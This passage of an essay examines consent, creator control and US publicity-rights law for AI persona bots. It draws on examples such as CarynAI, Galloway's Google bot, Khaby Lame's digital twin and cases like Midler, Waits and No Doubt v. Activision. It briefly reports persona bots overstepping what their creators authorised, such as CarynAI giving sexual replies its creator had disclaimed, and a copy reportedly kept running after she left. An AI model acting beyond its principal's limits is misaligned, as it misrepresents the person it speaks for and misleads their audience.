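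The friends were much less willing to raise a problem. They said they would usually let small errors pass, especially with someone they did not know well. One friend asked a clone for the worst film it had ever seen and got *The Room*, a popular answer online, but he knew the real person had never watched it. A stranger would probably have believed the answer, and participants thought a clone would shape their impression of a person more if they did not already know them. Most fans do not know the creator personally. If they behave like the friends, a creator's bot would mislead the people least likely to tell the creator.

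These results come mostly from people imagining products they had never used. None of them had used a clone of themselves, and they had friends and followers rather than paying audiences. The study is better evidence of what people worry about than of how often what they fear would happen.

### Does approving a persona cover every sentence?

The case that it does not has four premises:

1. Consent covers only what a person knew about or could reasonably foresee when giving it.
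2. A creator who approves a persona cannot foresee the sentences it will produce.
3. A persona bot presents those sentences as the creator's own.
4. Presenting words as someone's own requires that person's consent to the words.

If all four are true, a creator who has approved only the persona has not given the consent required each time the bot speaks.

People often delegate speech. A press officer answers questions that nobody predicted, a company licensed to use a celebrity's name writes advertisements, and a ghostwriter invents phrases. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that artists, musicians and authors have long used "ghost" assistants, and that the law lets people appoint proxies to make decisions for them. Most of these arrangements would be impossible if the person had to foresee or approve every sentence.

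The premises require too much detail. Marsh can't foresee how the bot will word an answer about tent pegs, but she can foresee that it will give such answers, and agreeing to that kind of answer seems to be enough. If the bot tells a viewer that a three-kilogram tent is too heavy for a week's walk, she can hardly complain that she never approved the sentence.

The reply works less well outside the subjects she had in mind. A client normally reads a ghostwriter's draft before publishing it, and a press officer speaks as a press officer, so listeners know whose words they are hearing. Most importantly, human agents usually notice when a request falls outside their job and can ask the person they represent, whereas a bot tends to answer anyway. The dating coach Matthew Hussey, quoted by Gizmodo, says of his own bot, "I literally can't do what it is doing". He is right that it can hold more conversations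 than he can, but this also means one misunderstanding can reach thousands of people before he hears of it.

Delegation therefore seems to cover sentences that nobody foresaw, as long as the creator agreed to that kind of sentence and the bot reliably keeps to it. Marjorie's delegation would have covered an awkward sentence from CarynAI about skincare. It probably did not cover the bot's explicit replies, even though she had agreed to a virtual girlfriend, because she had said publicly that the bot did not engage with sexual advances.

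A creator may be responsible for a reply she never consented to. She chose to put the bot in front of her fans, so she may owe them an apology for the reply, much as parents apologise when their child breaks a window. She may still have a justified complaint against the company that ran the bot.

### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

Danaher and Nyholm's proposal covers more than consent. They define a personalised digital duplicate as a partial digital recreation of a real person that can act at least somewhat independently. Making and using one is permissible, they argue, if it meets five conditions:

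- The person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It produces some value, however small, that is not merely in the eye of its user.
- The people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation does not call for the real person to be present.

They call this a minimally viable permissibility principle, by analogy with the minimally viable products that companies release first. They want a principle that people with very different moral views could accept. A duplicate that meets all the conditions is permissible, though not necessarily a good idea. A duplicate that fails one of them might still be acceptable for some other reason.

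The principle is partly an answer to Daniel Dennett, who wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people", by which he meant all artificial person-like beings. Dennett had nevertheless agreed to the experiment that imitated him, and Danaher and Nyholm think it met their conditions. Those conditions are harder for a commercial bot to meet. Danaher and Nyholm expect the one about reducing risks to be the most difficult, because digital copies are easy to make and hard to destroy. CarynAI's first maker, for example, reportedly kept a version running after Marjorie had moved to another company.

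The last condition is awkward for creators. In Danaher and Nyholm's clearest example, someone sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening, when the value of the chat lies in that person listening. Few people who ask a podcaster about pricing need him to answer personally. But a fan who writes to a singer about a bereavement may well want the singer to have read the message, and a bot can't provide that, however good its reply. So even if the singer fully consented and the bot was clearly labelled, it might not be a suitable recipient.

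McIlroy-Young and colleagues give no test for when a bot is permissible, but the four roles they describe show where consent is likely to fail. They argue that privacy and consent matter less when one person is the target, builder and operator, though questions such as disclosure and the value of the bot's work remain. Creator bots seldom fit that description fully. Rachitsky writes Lennybot's settings, but Delphi runs the service. A creator may also want a bot that differs from her, such as a more polite version, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that this might deceive the people who talk to it. Her consent settles only her own complaint about the misrepresentation.

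Later work mostly tries to make Danaher and Nyholm's conditions more practical. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that the conditions need to be backed by enforceable legal rights and by systems that control the underlying data. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, 2026) proposes judging duplicates by harm and proportionality, with support from values such as permission to use information, transparency and authenticity. The weight of each value would vary between fields such as medicine and entertainment. Under this approach, Marsh's bot could need stricter safeguards for a question about a chest infection than for one about a tent.

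### Fan-made bots, public work and late approval

The singer Jungkook apparently never agreed to the Character.AI bot that flirts in his name. Danaher and Nyholm's conditions are only jointly sufficient, so his lack of consent does not by itself prove that the bot is morally wrong. They also respond to the objection that if someone may throw darts at a picture of their boss in private, they may make a private duplicate of the boss for the same purpose. They answer that a duplicate is unlikely to stay private and requires more personal data than a picture does.

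The point about privacy applies strongly to a site built for sharing characters, but the point about data is weaker there because most of the site's bots seem to contain little more than a name and a short description. A fan who makes a flirtatious bot of a singer and never shows it to anyone probably harms him about as much as a daydream would. Publishing the bot to millions of people is different, and the case for asking him first grows with the number of users and the amount of sexual content.

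Publishing work does not by itself give permission for a chatbot to impersonate its creator, though builders sometimes treat it that way. A creator who publishes 400 videos does expect people to learn from them, quote them and perhaps imitate them, and chess players study their opponents' published games without asking for consent. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that a model of a person can raise a question of consent even if all the data was public and the person knew about it, because the model can generalise from the whole record and respond to new situations in ways a reader could not. Someone who publishes a book has not agreed to answer readers' letters. Silence is no better as evidence of agreement, which is also the weakness of an opt-out like Grammarly's.

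Creators can also approve a bot after it exists. In a 2024 keynote, the psychologist Martin Seligman presented "Ask Martin", a chatbot built from his writings and talks, as an example of how coaches could use AI, according to the Institute of Coaching's *Positive Psychology and Coaching*. This is good evidence that he approved of the bot at the time, but it can't establish that he gave permission before anyone built it.

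Suppose a stranger releases a bot of a psychologist, and she likes it when she finally sees it. Her approval is better informed than most advance consent, because she can talk to the finished product. It may also be less voluntary, because the builder may be an admirer and refusing would take away something people have come to rely on. She can authorise the bot from that day on and forgive what happened before. But she had no chance to refuse the risk the builder took with her name, and that risk was the same whether or not she ended up liking the bot. If the builder had shown her a private prototype before releasing the bot, she could have judged the real thing while it was still easy to say no.

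## How creators control a bot after agreeing to it

A creator who has agreed to a persona bot still needs some control over it once fans start using it. Control here means being able to set the bot's limits, see what it says, correct it, stop it, and recover the materials that went into it. A creator may have only some of these powers. Caryn Marjorie, for example, could shut CarynAI down in the end, but at first she could read a chat only if the fan shared it.

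### What platforms offer

Limits are the easiest of the five to get. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) advised people who made AI characters to write banned topics into the instructions, in the form "You REFUSE to discuss cryptocurrency". It also suggested writing sample refusals in the character's tone, which can help because a creator's archive seldom shows how she turns a question down. Instructions like these make a refusal more likely but don't guarantee it. Makers could also test a character privately before releasing it to the public, by restricting its audience to themselves or close friends.

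Creators have a harder time seeing what a bot says. Delphi lets them monitor conversations. Meta's handbook describes a test chat in which makers could talk to their own character, but no way to read other people's chats with it. Fans could use typed commands to view and delete what the character remembered about them.

Correcting a published AI Studio character took time, because Meta reviewed each new version and left the previous one running until it approved the change. If Tilda Marsh's bot were telling people with chest infections to go hillwalking, she would do better to hide it than to edit it and wait. Since August 2026, people have been unable to edit AI characters while Meta moves the existing ones to newer models. If that includes creators' AIs, a bot could behave differently on a new model under the same instructions, and its creator could not adjust them.

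A creator could stop an Instagram bot by switching off its automatic replies. GadgetsToUse (2025) reported that makers could also delete a character, but Meta's August notice doesn't mention deletion. YouTube offers firmer control over its AI avatars, which put a creator's face and voice into generated videos. Only the creator can use the avatar, and they can delete it at any time. This control is easier to guarantee for a video tool that runs only when the creator asks than for a chatbot that answers strangers automatically at any hour.

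The power to recover materials is usually the weakest. Marsh still has her own copies of her videos, so she needs the company to delete its copies and everything it made from them. If the bot uses retrieval, that includes the archive and its searchable index. A cloned voice is another file that someone can copy, and a fine-tuned model may need retraining without her work. She would mostly have to take the company's word that it had done all this.

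### Scott Galloway's six-hour bot

The marketing professor and podcaster Scott Galloway stopped his bot on the day it launched. Google Labs had built it as part of an experiment called Portraits, based it on more than 1,200 of his books, podcasts, posts and videos, and presented it as a "decision mentor" for people facing major decisions. Galloway (2025) writes in *Love Algorithmically* that the idea came from a former graduate instructor of his who now worked at Google, and that no money changed hands. He gets 20 to 30 thoughtful emails a day asking for advice and can answer only a fraction.

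Google set the bot up to avoid mental health advice and users under 18, and it directed anyone who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. Galloway thought its answers came reasonably close to his own, and he reports no bad reply. He changed his mind because of what he had since learned about other chatbots, especially from an interview with the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before he died. Galloway's worst fear was that a young man would harm himself after turning to an AI version of a real person for companionship.

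A contract that let Galloway withdraw only if Google broke its promises would therefore not have helped him. His exit was probably easy because the bot was a free experiment, only hours old. A company that had bought exclusive rights would have had much more reason to resist. Galloway doesn't mention what happened to Google's copy of his archive.

One commenter suggested that the creator could have kept the bot but limited each session to 20 questions or an hour, with a week's wait before the next. This would have addressed his worry about dependence fairly directly.

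### Reading the logs without spying on fans

Creators have a good reason to read their bots' conversations, since people may blame them for what the bots say. Fans have an equally good reason to object. A fan who tells Marsh's bot that he is camping because his marriage has ended may be confiding in it because Marsh isn't there, and he may also meet her at a book signing.

The conflict is sharper when fans can delete their chats. In AI chats with businesses, Meta gives users a command that deletes the current conversation for the user, the business and Meta. The same command in creators' bots would suit a fan who regrets a confession, but it would also destroy the evidence if the bot had given him dangerous advice.

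Creators can learn a lot about their bots without reading fans' private messages. Marsh could test the bot herself, or pay someone to pose as a lonely fan for ninety messages. The company could also send her random excerpts with names and places removed, though an unusual enough story would still identify the fan who told it. She would see a full transcript only if the fan reported or shared it, or perhaps if there were a serious threat to someone's safety. Reading every conversation is hard to justify, even if fans are notified, because she would learn much more about the fans than about the bot.

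### Legal limits on broad grants

Companies sometimes ask for rights to a person's likeness in any form, for any purpose. California's AB 2602, now section 927 of the state's Labor Code, makes some of these clauses unenforceable against new performances from 2025 onwards. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services, and a clause fails only if all three of these are true:

- It allows a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
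- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. (A vague clause can still survive if the uses fit the contract and the basic character of the original recording.)
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the statute requires. The lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms clearly stated in a document the person signed. A union counts if its collective agreement expressly covers digital replicas.

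Suppose a California retailer hires Marsh to present its weekly livestreams under a contract that lets it use her likeness "in any AI product", then replaces her with a talking replica. If she had no lawyer or union, she has a strong argument that the clause is unenforceable. If her lawyer negotiated those rights properly, the clause stands despite being vague. If the contract had specifically described a voice bot that answers shoppers' questions about tents, the clause would probably stand even if she had signed without a lawyer or union.

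AB 2602 protects influencers from vague clauses only if they have neither a lawyer nor a union. It doesn't protect them from bad terms that are stated specifically. New York's equivalent, section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, has applied since the start of 2025 and sets nearly the same test.

Many persona bots fall outside both laws. A text-only bot uses neither voice nor likeness as the statutes define them. A creator who signs up to Delphi is buying a service and probably isn't agreeing to perform one. A vendor could also argue that the bot replaces no work, because nobody would have answered 100,000 messages a day in person. AB 2602 may also not cover live speech, because it refers to performances "fixed" after a certain date. "Fixed" normally means recorded, and a bot's spoken replies may not be.

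SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, has negotiated similar protections for its members. Under the agreement that ended its 2023 film and television strike, producers need clear and conspicuous consent to a replica, based on a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. That requirement suits film, where a producer can describe the scene. The union's 2025 video game agreement is more relevant to chatbots because it has separate terms for replicas that generate new dialogue while someone plays. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, which few individual creators could negotiate.

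Disputes can arise under these agreements even when the person imitated has consented. James Earl Jones's family approved Fortnite's talking Darth Vader, but in May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against an Epic Games subsidiary, claiming that it had replaced union voice work without bargaining. The union has had an agreement for influencers' sponsored content since 2021, but a podcaster or professor who sets up a persona bot usually has no union employer to hold to any of these terms.

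### Khaby Lame's digital twin

In January 2026 Khaby Lame, the most followed creator on TikTok, appeared to have sold the rights to a digital twin as part of a $975 million deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong-based company, was buying the firm that managed his brand and paying entirely in its own shares. The agreement authorised the use of his image, voice and behaviour to generate original content in several languages. That grant is very broad, and it is odd for Lame because his comedy is almost wordless, so a talking twin would have little of his speech to draw on.

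The sale may never have closed. Chowdhry (2026), in *Rich Sparkle Holdings Closes Acquisition of Khaby Lame-Linked Step Distinctive*, relied on the company's announcement that the purchase was complete. But TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* found that closing still depended on due diligence and stock exchange approval as of a 31 March regulatory filing. According to Shopifreaks, the terms in an earlier filing would have voided the deal if the parties had not met its conditions by 28 February. No reliable later report seems to confirm that it closed.

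There was also no sign by then that Lame's company had received the 75 million shares it was due. Rich Sparkle's share price had fallen from $150 to $8.52. Some of the people TheWrap interviewed suspected a scheme to inflate the share price, though two of them doubted that Lame knew of one. Neither Lame nor Rich Sparkle responded to TheWrap's questions. The lawyer Edward Klaris advised creators in such deals to insist on guaranteed payments.

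It is also unclear who would have controlled the twin. TheWrap reports that Rich Sparkle would have had exclusive access to it for 36 months, while Chowdhry says exclusive operating rights would have gone to a third company. If the twin had said something on a livestream that Lame hated, he would have needed to know which company could switch it off.

### A sample licence

Suppose a company offers to run a paid bot of Marsh that uses her voice. Eight clauses in the contract would give her most of the control described above.

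1. Topics. "The bot may discuss camping equipment and Marsh's published reviews, and must decline everything else." A list of permitted subjects is safer than a list of banned ones, because nobody thinks of every bad subject in advance. With no clause at all, the company could say that walking with a chest infection is a perfectly normal outdoor topic.

2. Intimacy. "The bot must not take part in romantic or sexual conversation, including role play, whoever starts it." If the clause banned only explicit content, the company could still sell flirtation in her voice. The last three words matter because the company will otherwise blame the user.

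3. Approval. "Marsh must test and approve the bot before release, and again before any change to its model, voice or pricing." Without this, she could approve a careful bot and find a different one speaking for her in March. Pricing belongs here because a switch from a flat fee to a charge per minute gives the company a new reason to prolong chats.

4. Duration. "This licence lasts twelve months, or until Marsh's death if sooner, and renews only if she agrees in writing." Under a perpetual licence, the bot could still be giving her 2026 opinions in 2046. The NO FAKES Act, the US federal bill, would cap such licences at ten years for adults, which is a long time to be stuck with a bad vendor.

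5. Audit. "Each month the company will send Marsh 200 randomly chosen excerpts, with identifying details removed, and every conversation that a user has reported and agreed to share." If the company chose the excerpts, it would presumably choose nice ones. If it sent none, she might first hear about a problem from a journalist.

6. Withdrawal. "Marsh may withdraw for any reason. The company will stop the bot within 24 hours and, within 30 days, delete her archive, its index, her voice model and any model trained on her work." A right to leave only after a breach would not have helped Galloway. The company can fairly ask her to return the unused part of an advance, but a large exit fee would make the right worthless.

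7. Insolvency. "Marsh's materials and voice model never become the company's property, and the licence ends if the company stops operating the bot." Without such a clause, her voice could end up on a list of assets for sale, or a stray copy could keep running, as reportedly happened with CarynAI. The clause ties the ending to the bot's operation because US bankruptcy courts generally refuse to enforce terms that end a contract merely because a company has filed for bankruptcy. Even so, a court could delay her, so a short licence is the better protection.

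8. Sale. "The company may not transfer or sublicense these rights, or come under new ownership, without Marsh's written consent." A ban on transfers alone leaves a gap, since a buyer can purchase the whole company and get the licence with it. Lame's deal took roughly that form, although there he was the one selling.

Few creators could get a vendor to sign all of these terms, and most platforms offer standard terms that creators accept with a click. Creators without bargaining power can still limit the damage by uploading only public work, keeping their voice out of the bot and paying monthly.

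### Finding unauthorised copies

These clauses don't bind someone who builds a bot without asking the creator. The creator has to find that bot before acting against it, and the best-known detection tools look for faces. In October 2025, YouTube opened its likeness detection to creators in its partner programme. Creators submit an identity document and a short video of themselves, and YouTube looks for their face in other people's uploads. They then review the matches and can request removal. This helps against deepfake videos on YouTube, but it can't find a text-only bot on another site because there is no face to match.

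Searching by name works better for text bots, but it is easy to evade. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus* summarises an NBC News investigation that found a bot called "Taylor Swif", pictured as a brunette woman playing a guitar. An exact search for the singer's name would miss it, and so would face matching. Meta removed the bots that NBC had pointed out, but other bots of the same people stayed up. Business Insider found a bot on Meta's service that claimed to be the YouTuber MrBeast, "the real deal!", and Meta deleted it after the reporter emailed. Meta's rules already banned making bots of living public figures without permission.

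In both cases, reporters searched for the bots. A creator who searched might find little, since Character.AI's index has left out popular bots of real people. The platforms can search much more effectively because they hold every bot's name, picture and instructions. They could easily use a language model to match "Taylor Swif" to Taylor Swift, and could also have it ask each new bot who it is before publishing it.

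## What older publicity-rights cases imply for chatbots

A creator usually has no contract with whoever built an unauthorised bot of her. In the United States, her main legal claim is the right of publicity, a person's right under state law to control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or identity. Judges worked out most of its limits in disputes over chewing gum, car commercials, robots and video games. None involved a chatbot, but several involved a machine or a hired imitator portraying someone without their consent.

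### The elements in California and New York

California protects the right of publicity through both a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, and common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. A person can sue under both at once. New York protects living people only through a statute, sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law.

| | California statute | California common law | New York statute |
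|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant used | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity, perhaps by any means | Name, portrait, picture or voice |
| Purpose | In products, or for advertising or selling | Any advantage, commercial or otherwise | Advertising or trade |
| Consent that defeats the claim | Prior consent | Consent | Written consent |
| State of mind | Knowing use | Mistake is no defence | Knowing use matters only for extra damages |

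Goodwin (1992), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, quoted the usual common-law elements from an earlier California case, which the actor Clint Eastwood brought over a tabloid's use of his name and photograph:

1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The defendant took the plaintiff's name or likeness for its own advantage.
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury as a result.

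The second element mentions only name and likeness, and judges have disagreed for decades about whether to read it literally. For the statutory claim, courts also look for a direct connection between the use and the commercial purpose, so a passing mention of Tilda Marsh in a camping guide would not meet that test.

New York's purpose requirement covers fewer uses than its wording suggests. Rosenthal and Werbin, two lawyers who summarise the state's cases, note that its courts have read free-speech limits into the statute for news, art, film, parody and much else. For example, a newspaper doesn't use someone's name for "trade" merely because it sells copies.

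### A right to license and a right to perform

The idea that people can sell their identity, and not only keep it private, comes from a dispute between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs with its gum, but its rival Topps used the same players. Topps argued that New York law protected only the players' privacy, so they had no exclusive right to sell and their contracts with Haelan were merely promises not to sue it. Frank (1953), in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc*, held that a player also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant it to one company alone. He reasoned that ball players and actors are seldom hurt by seeing their faces in advertisements, but would earn little from a right that could not keep rival advertisers out.

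If Marsh sold a company the exclusive right to run her bot, the same reasoning would let the company sue a competitor that knowingly launched another bot of her. *Haelan* interpreted New York law, but New York's highest court has since held that the state has no separate common-law right of publicity, so the case now matters more in other states.

The U.S. Supreme Court has decided one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). In his act, which lasted about 15 seconds, Hugo Zacchini was shot from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away. He asked a reporter at an Ohio county fair not to film it. The reporter returned the next day and filmed the whole act, and his station showed it on the evening news. By five votes to four, the Court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, did not shield the station from paying damages.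 The Court reasoned that people who can watch the act free on television are less willing to pay to see it, and that performers need some prospect of income to develop an act. It thought this might be the strongest kind of publicity case, because the station took the act that had made Zacchini known.

A creator who sells conversation could make a similar complaint. The spiritual teacher David Ghiyam charges for coaching, and an unauthorised bot that coached people in his name would compete with the coaching he is known for. But the Court also noted that nobody was trying to stop the station from staging its own human cannonball act. A bot that composes new advice looks more like a rival act than a recording of Ghiyam's. *Zacchini* would help him much more if the bot recited his paid course almost word for word, though copyright would probably help him then too.

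### Imitated voices

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a car commercial. Her manager said she wasn't interested. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Hedwig did it so well that people who knew Midler's voice thought they were hearing Midler.

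In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Ford's advertising agency had a licence for the song in its commercial and used neither Bette Midler's name nor her picture, but it hired another singer, Ula Hedwig, to imitate her voice. Noonan (1988) held that California's statute did not help Midler, because it covers a person's actual voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. He found that she did have a claim under common law, because a seller commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He stressed that this did not cover every vocal imitation in an advertisement.

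A cloned voice doesn't fit neatly under either of these two rulings. There is no human imitator like Hedwig, and the software derives the sound from the creator's own recordings. A creator can therefore argue that the bot uses her voice in the statutory sense, while the bot's maker can answer that the software produces a new sound that merely resembles hers. *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a recent case on cloned voices, raises this question under New York's statute. The question matters less under California common law, because *Midler* already covers deliberate imitations.

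Noonan's rule applied to singers, but he started by observing that people recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone. That seems equally true of a podcaster whom listeners have heard for 300 hours.

The gravelly-voiced singer Tom Waits won the next such case at trial. He refused to do commercials and often said in public that musicians shouldn't. In 1988 Frito-Lay ran a radio advertisement for Doritos in which Stephen Carter, a fan who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits, sang a jingle modelled on a Waits song that parodied salesmanship. Staff at the advertising agency knew about *Midler* and worried that Carter sounded too much like Waits. They recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's.

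*Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (Boochever, 1992) upheld $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages. Three parts of the opinion bear on persona bots.

In Waits v. Frito-Lay, the company argued that only Tom Waits's own fans would know him. Judge Boochever ruled that a person need not be a superstar, as long as many people over a fairly large area know the voice, though the degree of fame could affect the size of the award. By that standard, many mid-sized creators would qualify.

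He also accepted that anyone may copy a style. The trial judge had told the jury that it wasn't enough for listeners to be reminded of Waits; people familiar with his voice had to believe he was singing. The maker of a clearly labelled bot could rely on this instruction, because a fan who has understood the label does not believe that the creator is replying.

Only $100,000 of Waits's compensation was for what he could have charged. The jury also gave him $200,000 for distress and $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future earnings, and Boochever thought it could reasonably conclude that the advertisement had made him look like a hypocrite. Those two awards are the closest these cases come to compensating someone for a failure of fidelity. If a bot in Marsh's voice recommended a sponsor's tent, her refusal to take sponsors would make the harm worse in much the same way. However, she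 would not need to show that the bot was inaccurate to have a claim, because even a perfectly faithful bot that she never agreed to would use her identity without consent.

Waits also won a federal claim for false endorsement under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, although Boochever struck out the separate $100,000 award because it compensated him twice for the same injury. That claim depends on whether the public is likely to think the person approved the product, and people could still think a creator approved a chatbot that is labeled "AI".

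### Robots that bring a person to mind

Vanna White turned the letters on the television game show Wheel of Fortune. To advertise a video recorder, Samsung used a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung had paid the other celebrities in the series of advertisements, but it neither asked White nor paid her.

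Goodwin agreed with Samsung that a mechanical robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute. But he held that her common-law claim could go to a jury, because that claim protects identity however a company appropriates it. He argued that if the law only listed forbidden methods, advertisers would invent new ones. Although no single feature of the robot identified White, its gown, wig, letter board and pose together pointed only to her. Samsung and its agency had also called the ad the "Vanna White" ad among themselves. *Catching Smoke, Nailing JELL-O to a Wall* reports that the jury later awarded her $403,000.

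Judge Alarcón, dissenting, thought Goodwin had confused White with her role as a game-show host. Blonde hair and evening gowns are common among such hosts, and the set belonged to the show.

The best-known objection came from Kozinski (1993), who dissented when the full court declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*. He complained that advertisers could now be liable for merely reminding the public of a celebrity. He wrote that nobody would think of White without the letter board, which would bring her to mind even if the figure beside it were a monkey in a wig. In his view, the ruling therefore gave her a right in what she did for a living. He argued that intellectual property law normally leaves room for others, as when copyright protects an author's words but not the idea of a detective story. A right in "identity" had no such limits and no exception for parody. Goodwin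 answered that his ruling covered only advertising that exploited fame to sell products.

Kozinski seems right that "identity" is too vague to be a good test on its own, and chatbots make the problem worse. A general model can produce camping advice in short, dry sentences even if nobody meant to imitate Tilda Marsh. Evidence of intent, which Kozinski played down in Samsung's case, would be more useful with chatbots, because a company that instructs its model to answer as Marsh has left a written record of whose identity it wanted.

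*Wendt v. Host International* took the dispute beyond advertising. Host ran airport bars themed on the television comedy *Cheers* under a licence from Paramount, the copyright owner. It installed two animatronic customers, called Hank and Bob, that resembled Norm and Cliff, the characters played by George Wendt and John Ratzenberger. The robots were a primitive sort of persona bot. According to Mental Floss' *Bar Fight*, a program gave them 30 conversations, including responses for customers.

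A trial judge found no facial resemblance to the actors and ruled for Host. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed in 1997 and held that a jury should decide. Kozinski (1999), dissenting in *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*, objected that a copyright owner can't show Norm without reminding people of Wendt, so the actors had gained a veto over characters they did not own. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, as ABC News' *Norm and Cliff Fight 'Cheers' Robots* reported, and the case reportedly settled the following year.

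*Wendt* matters most for bots of characters that a living actor made famous. The studio's permission may not be enough if the bot also evokes the actor. But *Wendt* is weaker authority than it first appears, because the Ninth Circuit decided only that the actors were entitled to a trial. It also decided only that the plaintiffs were entitled to a trial in the *Midler* and *White* appeals.

### The free-speech defence

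A novelist, filmmaker or satirist can often portray a real person without permission. California's courts distinguish this from ordinary exploitation using the transformative-use test, which the state's supreme court set out in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. The court asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In close cases, a court could also ask whether the work's value came mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a conventional portrait. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might pass because they comment on fame.

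A video game character can differ greatly from the person who sues over it. The singer Keirin Kirby sued Sega over Ulala, a very thin reporter in a game set in the twenty-fifth century, and lost. Fenwick's *California Superior Court Finds Use of Likeness of Former Panamanian Dictator* explains that the court saw Ulala as a fanciful character and more than a literal depiction of Kirby. Manuel Noriega, the former dictator, also lost his suit over a *Call of Duty* game, which showed him quite literally but as a minor figure in a large invented story.

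#### No Doubt's avatars

The closest case to an authorised bot that exceeds what the creator agreed to is *No Doubt v. Activision*. The rock band No Doubt agreed to appear in Band Hero, a 2009 game in which players control musicians on stage, and let Activision make avatars from the members' likenesses, character traits and performing styles, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc* (2011). The band said the contract covered three of its own songs. But as players advanced, they could unlock the avatars and have them perform several dozen other songs (Los Angeles Times' *No Doubt wins round in Activision lawsuit*, 2010). They could also make the singer Gwen Stefani's avatar sing in a man's voice. Activision had hired actors to perform the movements for the extra songs. When the band complained shortly before release, the company said it was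 too late to remove the feature.

The contract required the band's prior written approval for uses of its likeness. According to Midpage's *Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc*, the band had ten business days to review what Activision submitted. That sort of procedure works well for pictures, but it evidently did not keep a feature the band had never seen out of the finished game.

No Doubt sued Activision for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity, among other things. Activision asked the court to dismiss the publicity claim early, under a California procedure that protects defendants from weak suits over their speech. The company argued that the game was a creative work and that the avatars could do things the band never did, such as play in outer space.

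In *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc.*, Willhite (2011) rejected Activision's constitutional defense of its avatars of the band. Hervey (2011), a lawyer, explains that the avatars were still exact depictions of the band doing what had made it famous, even when they sang unfamiliar songs in fanciful places, and that Activision was using that fame to sell the game. Another judge on the California Court of Appeal would have reached the same result for a simpler reason. Activision had signed a contract limiting how it could use the band, so it could not then claim a constitutional right to ignore those limits. The state's supreme court declined to review the ruling in June 2011, according to Blanke (2015), and the parties settled the next year without a final court decision on whether Activision had broken the contract.

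For a persona bot, the ruling supports three fairly strong conclusions. A creator who agrees to some uses of her likeness has not consented to the rest. A company can't easily blame the user, since Activision built the feature that let players choose the songs. And a bot is not transformative merely because it says something the creator never said. If Marsh licensed a bot to discuss tents and the company let fans talk it into giving medical advice, she could sue for more than breach of contract. This matters because California allows punitive damages for violating someone's rights, but not for breaking a contract.

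The comparison is weaker where the contract is vague. Activision knew which songs it had added, whereas a chatbot's operator may not know what the bot will say. That uncertainty would not excuse the company if the licence listed permitted topics. But if the licence only authorised "conversations with fans", the company could plausibly argue that the licence covered every awkward conversation. This would have been the difficult point in a suit over CarynAI, depending on what Caryn Marjorie had signed.

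#### College players in a football game

In two 2013 appeals, courts considered whether letting users change an avatar affects a publicity-rights claim. Electronic Arts, a games company, sold a college football game whose unnamed players matched real athletes in details such as jersey number, height, weight, skin tone and home state. Two former college quarterbacks who had not agreed to appear in the game sued, Sam Keller in California and Ryan Hart in New Jersey.

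Electronic Arts pointed out that users could edit the players' appearance and abilities and write whole careers for them. The trial judge in Hart's case thought this made the game transformative. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reversed by two votes to one. It reasoned that if editing were enough, a company could copy anyone and escape liability by adding an editing menu. The default avatar still depicted Hart playing football for his college. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Keller, also two to one, because the game placed him in the setting where he had become known.

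The dissenting judges in both cases thought the majorities focused too narrowly on one avatar. They argued that each player was a small part of a huge game and that users supplied much of the creativity. This objection is good for a football game with thousands of interchangeable athletes, but much weaker for a chatbot with one character whose name is the reason people open it.

### Four bots of Tilda Marsh

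Suppose Marsh now lives in California, and four companies there sell bots inspired by her without asking her. Her success against each company would depend mostly on what its bot takes from her and what the company adds.

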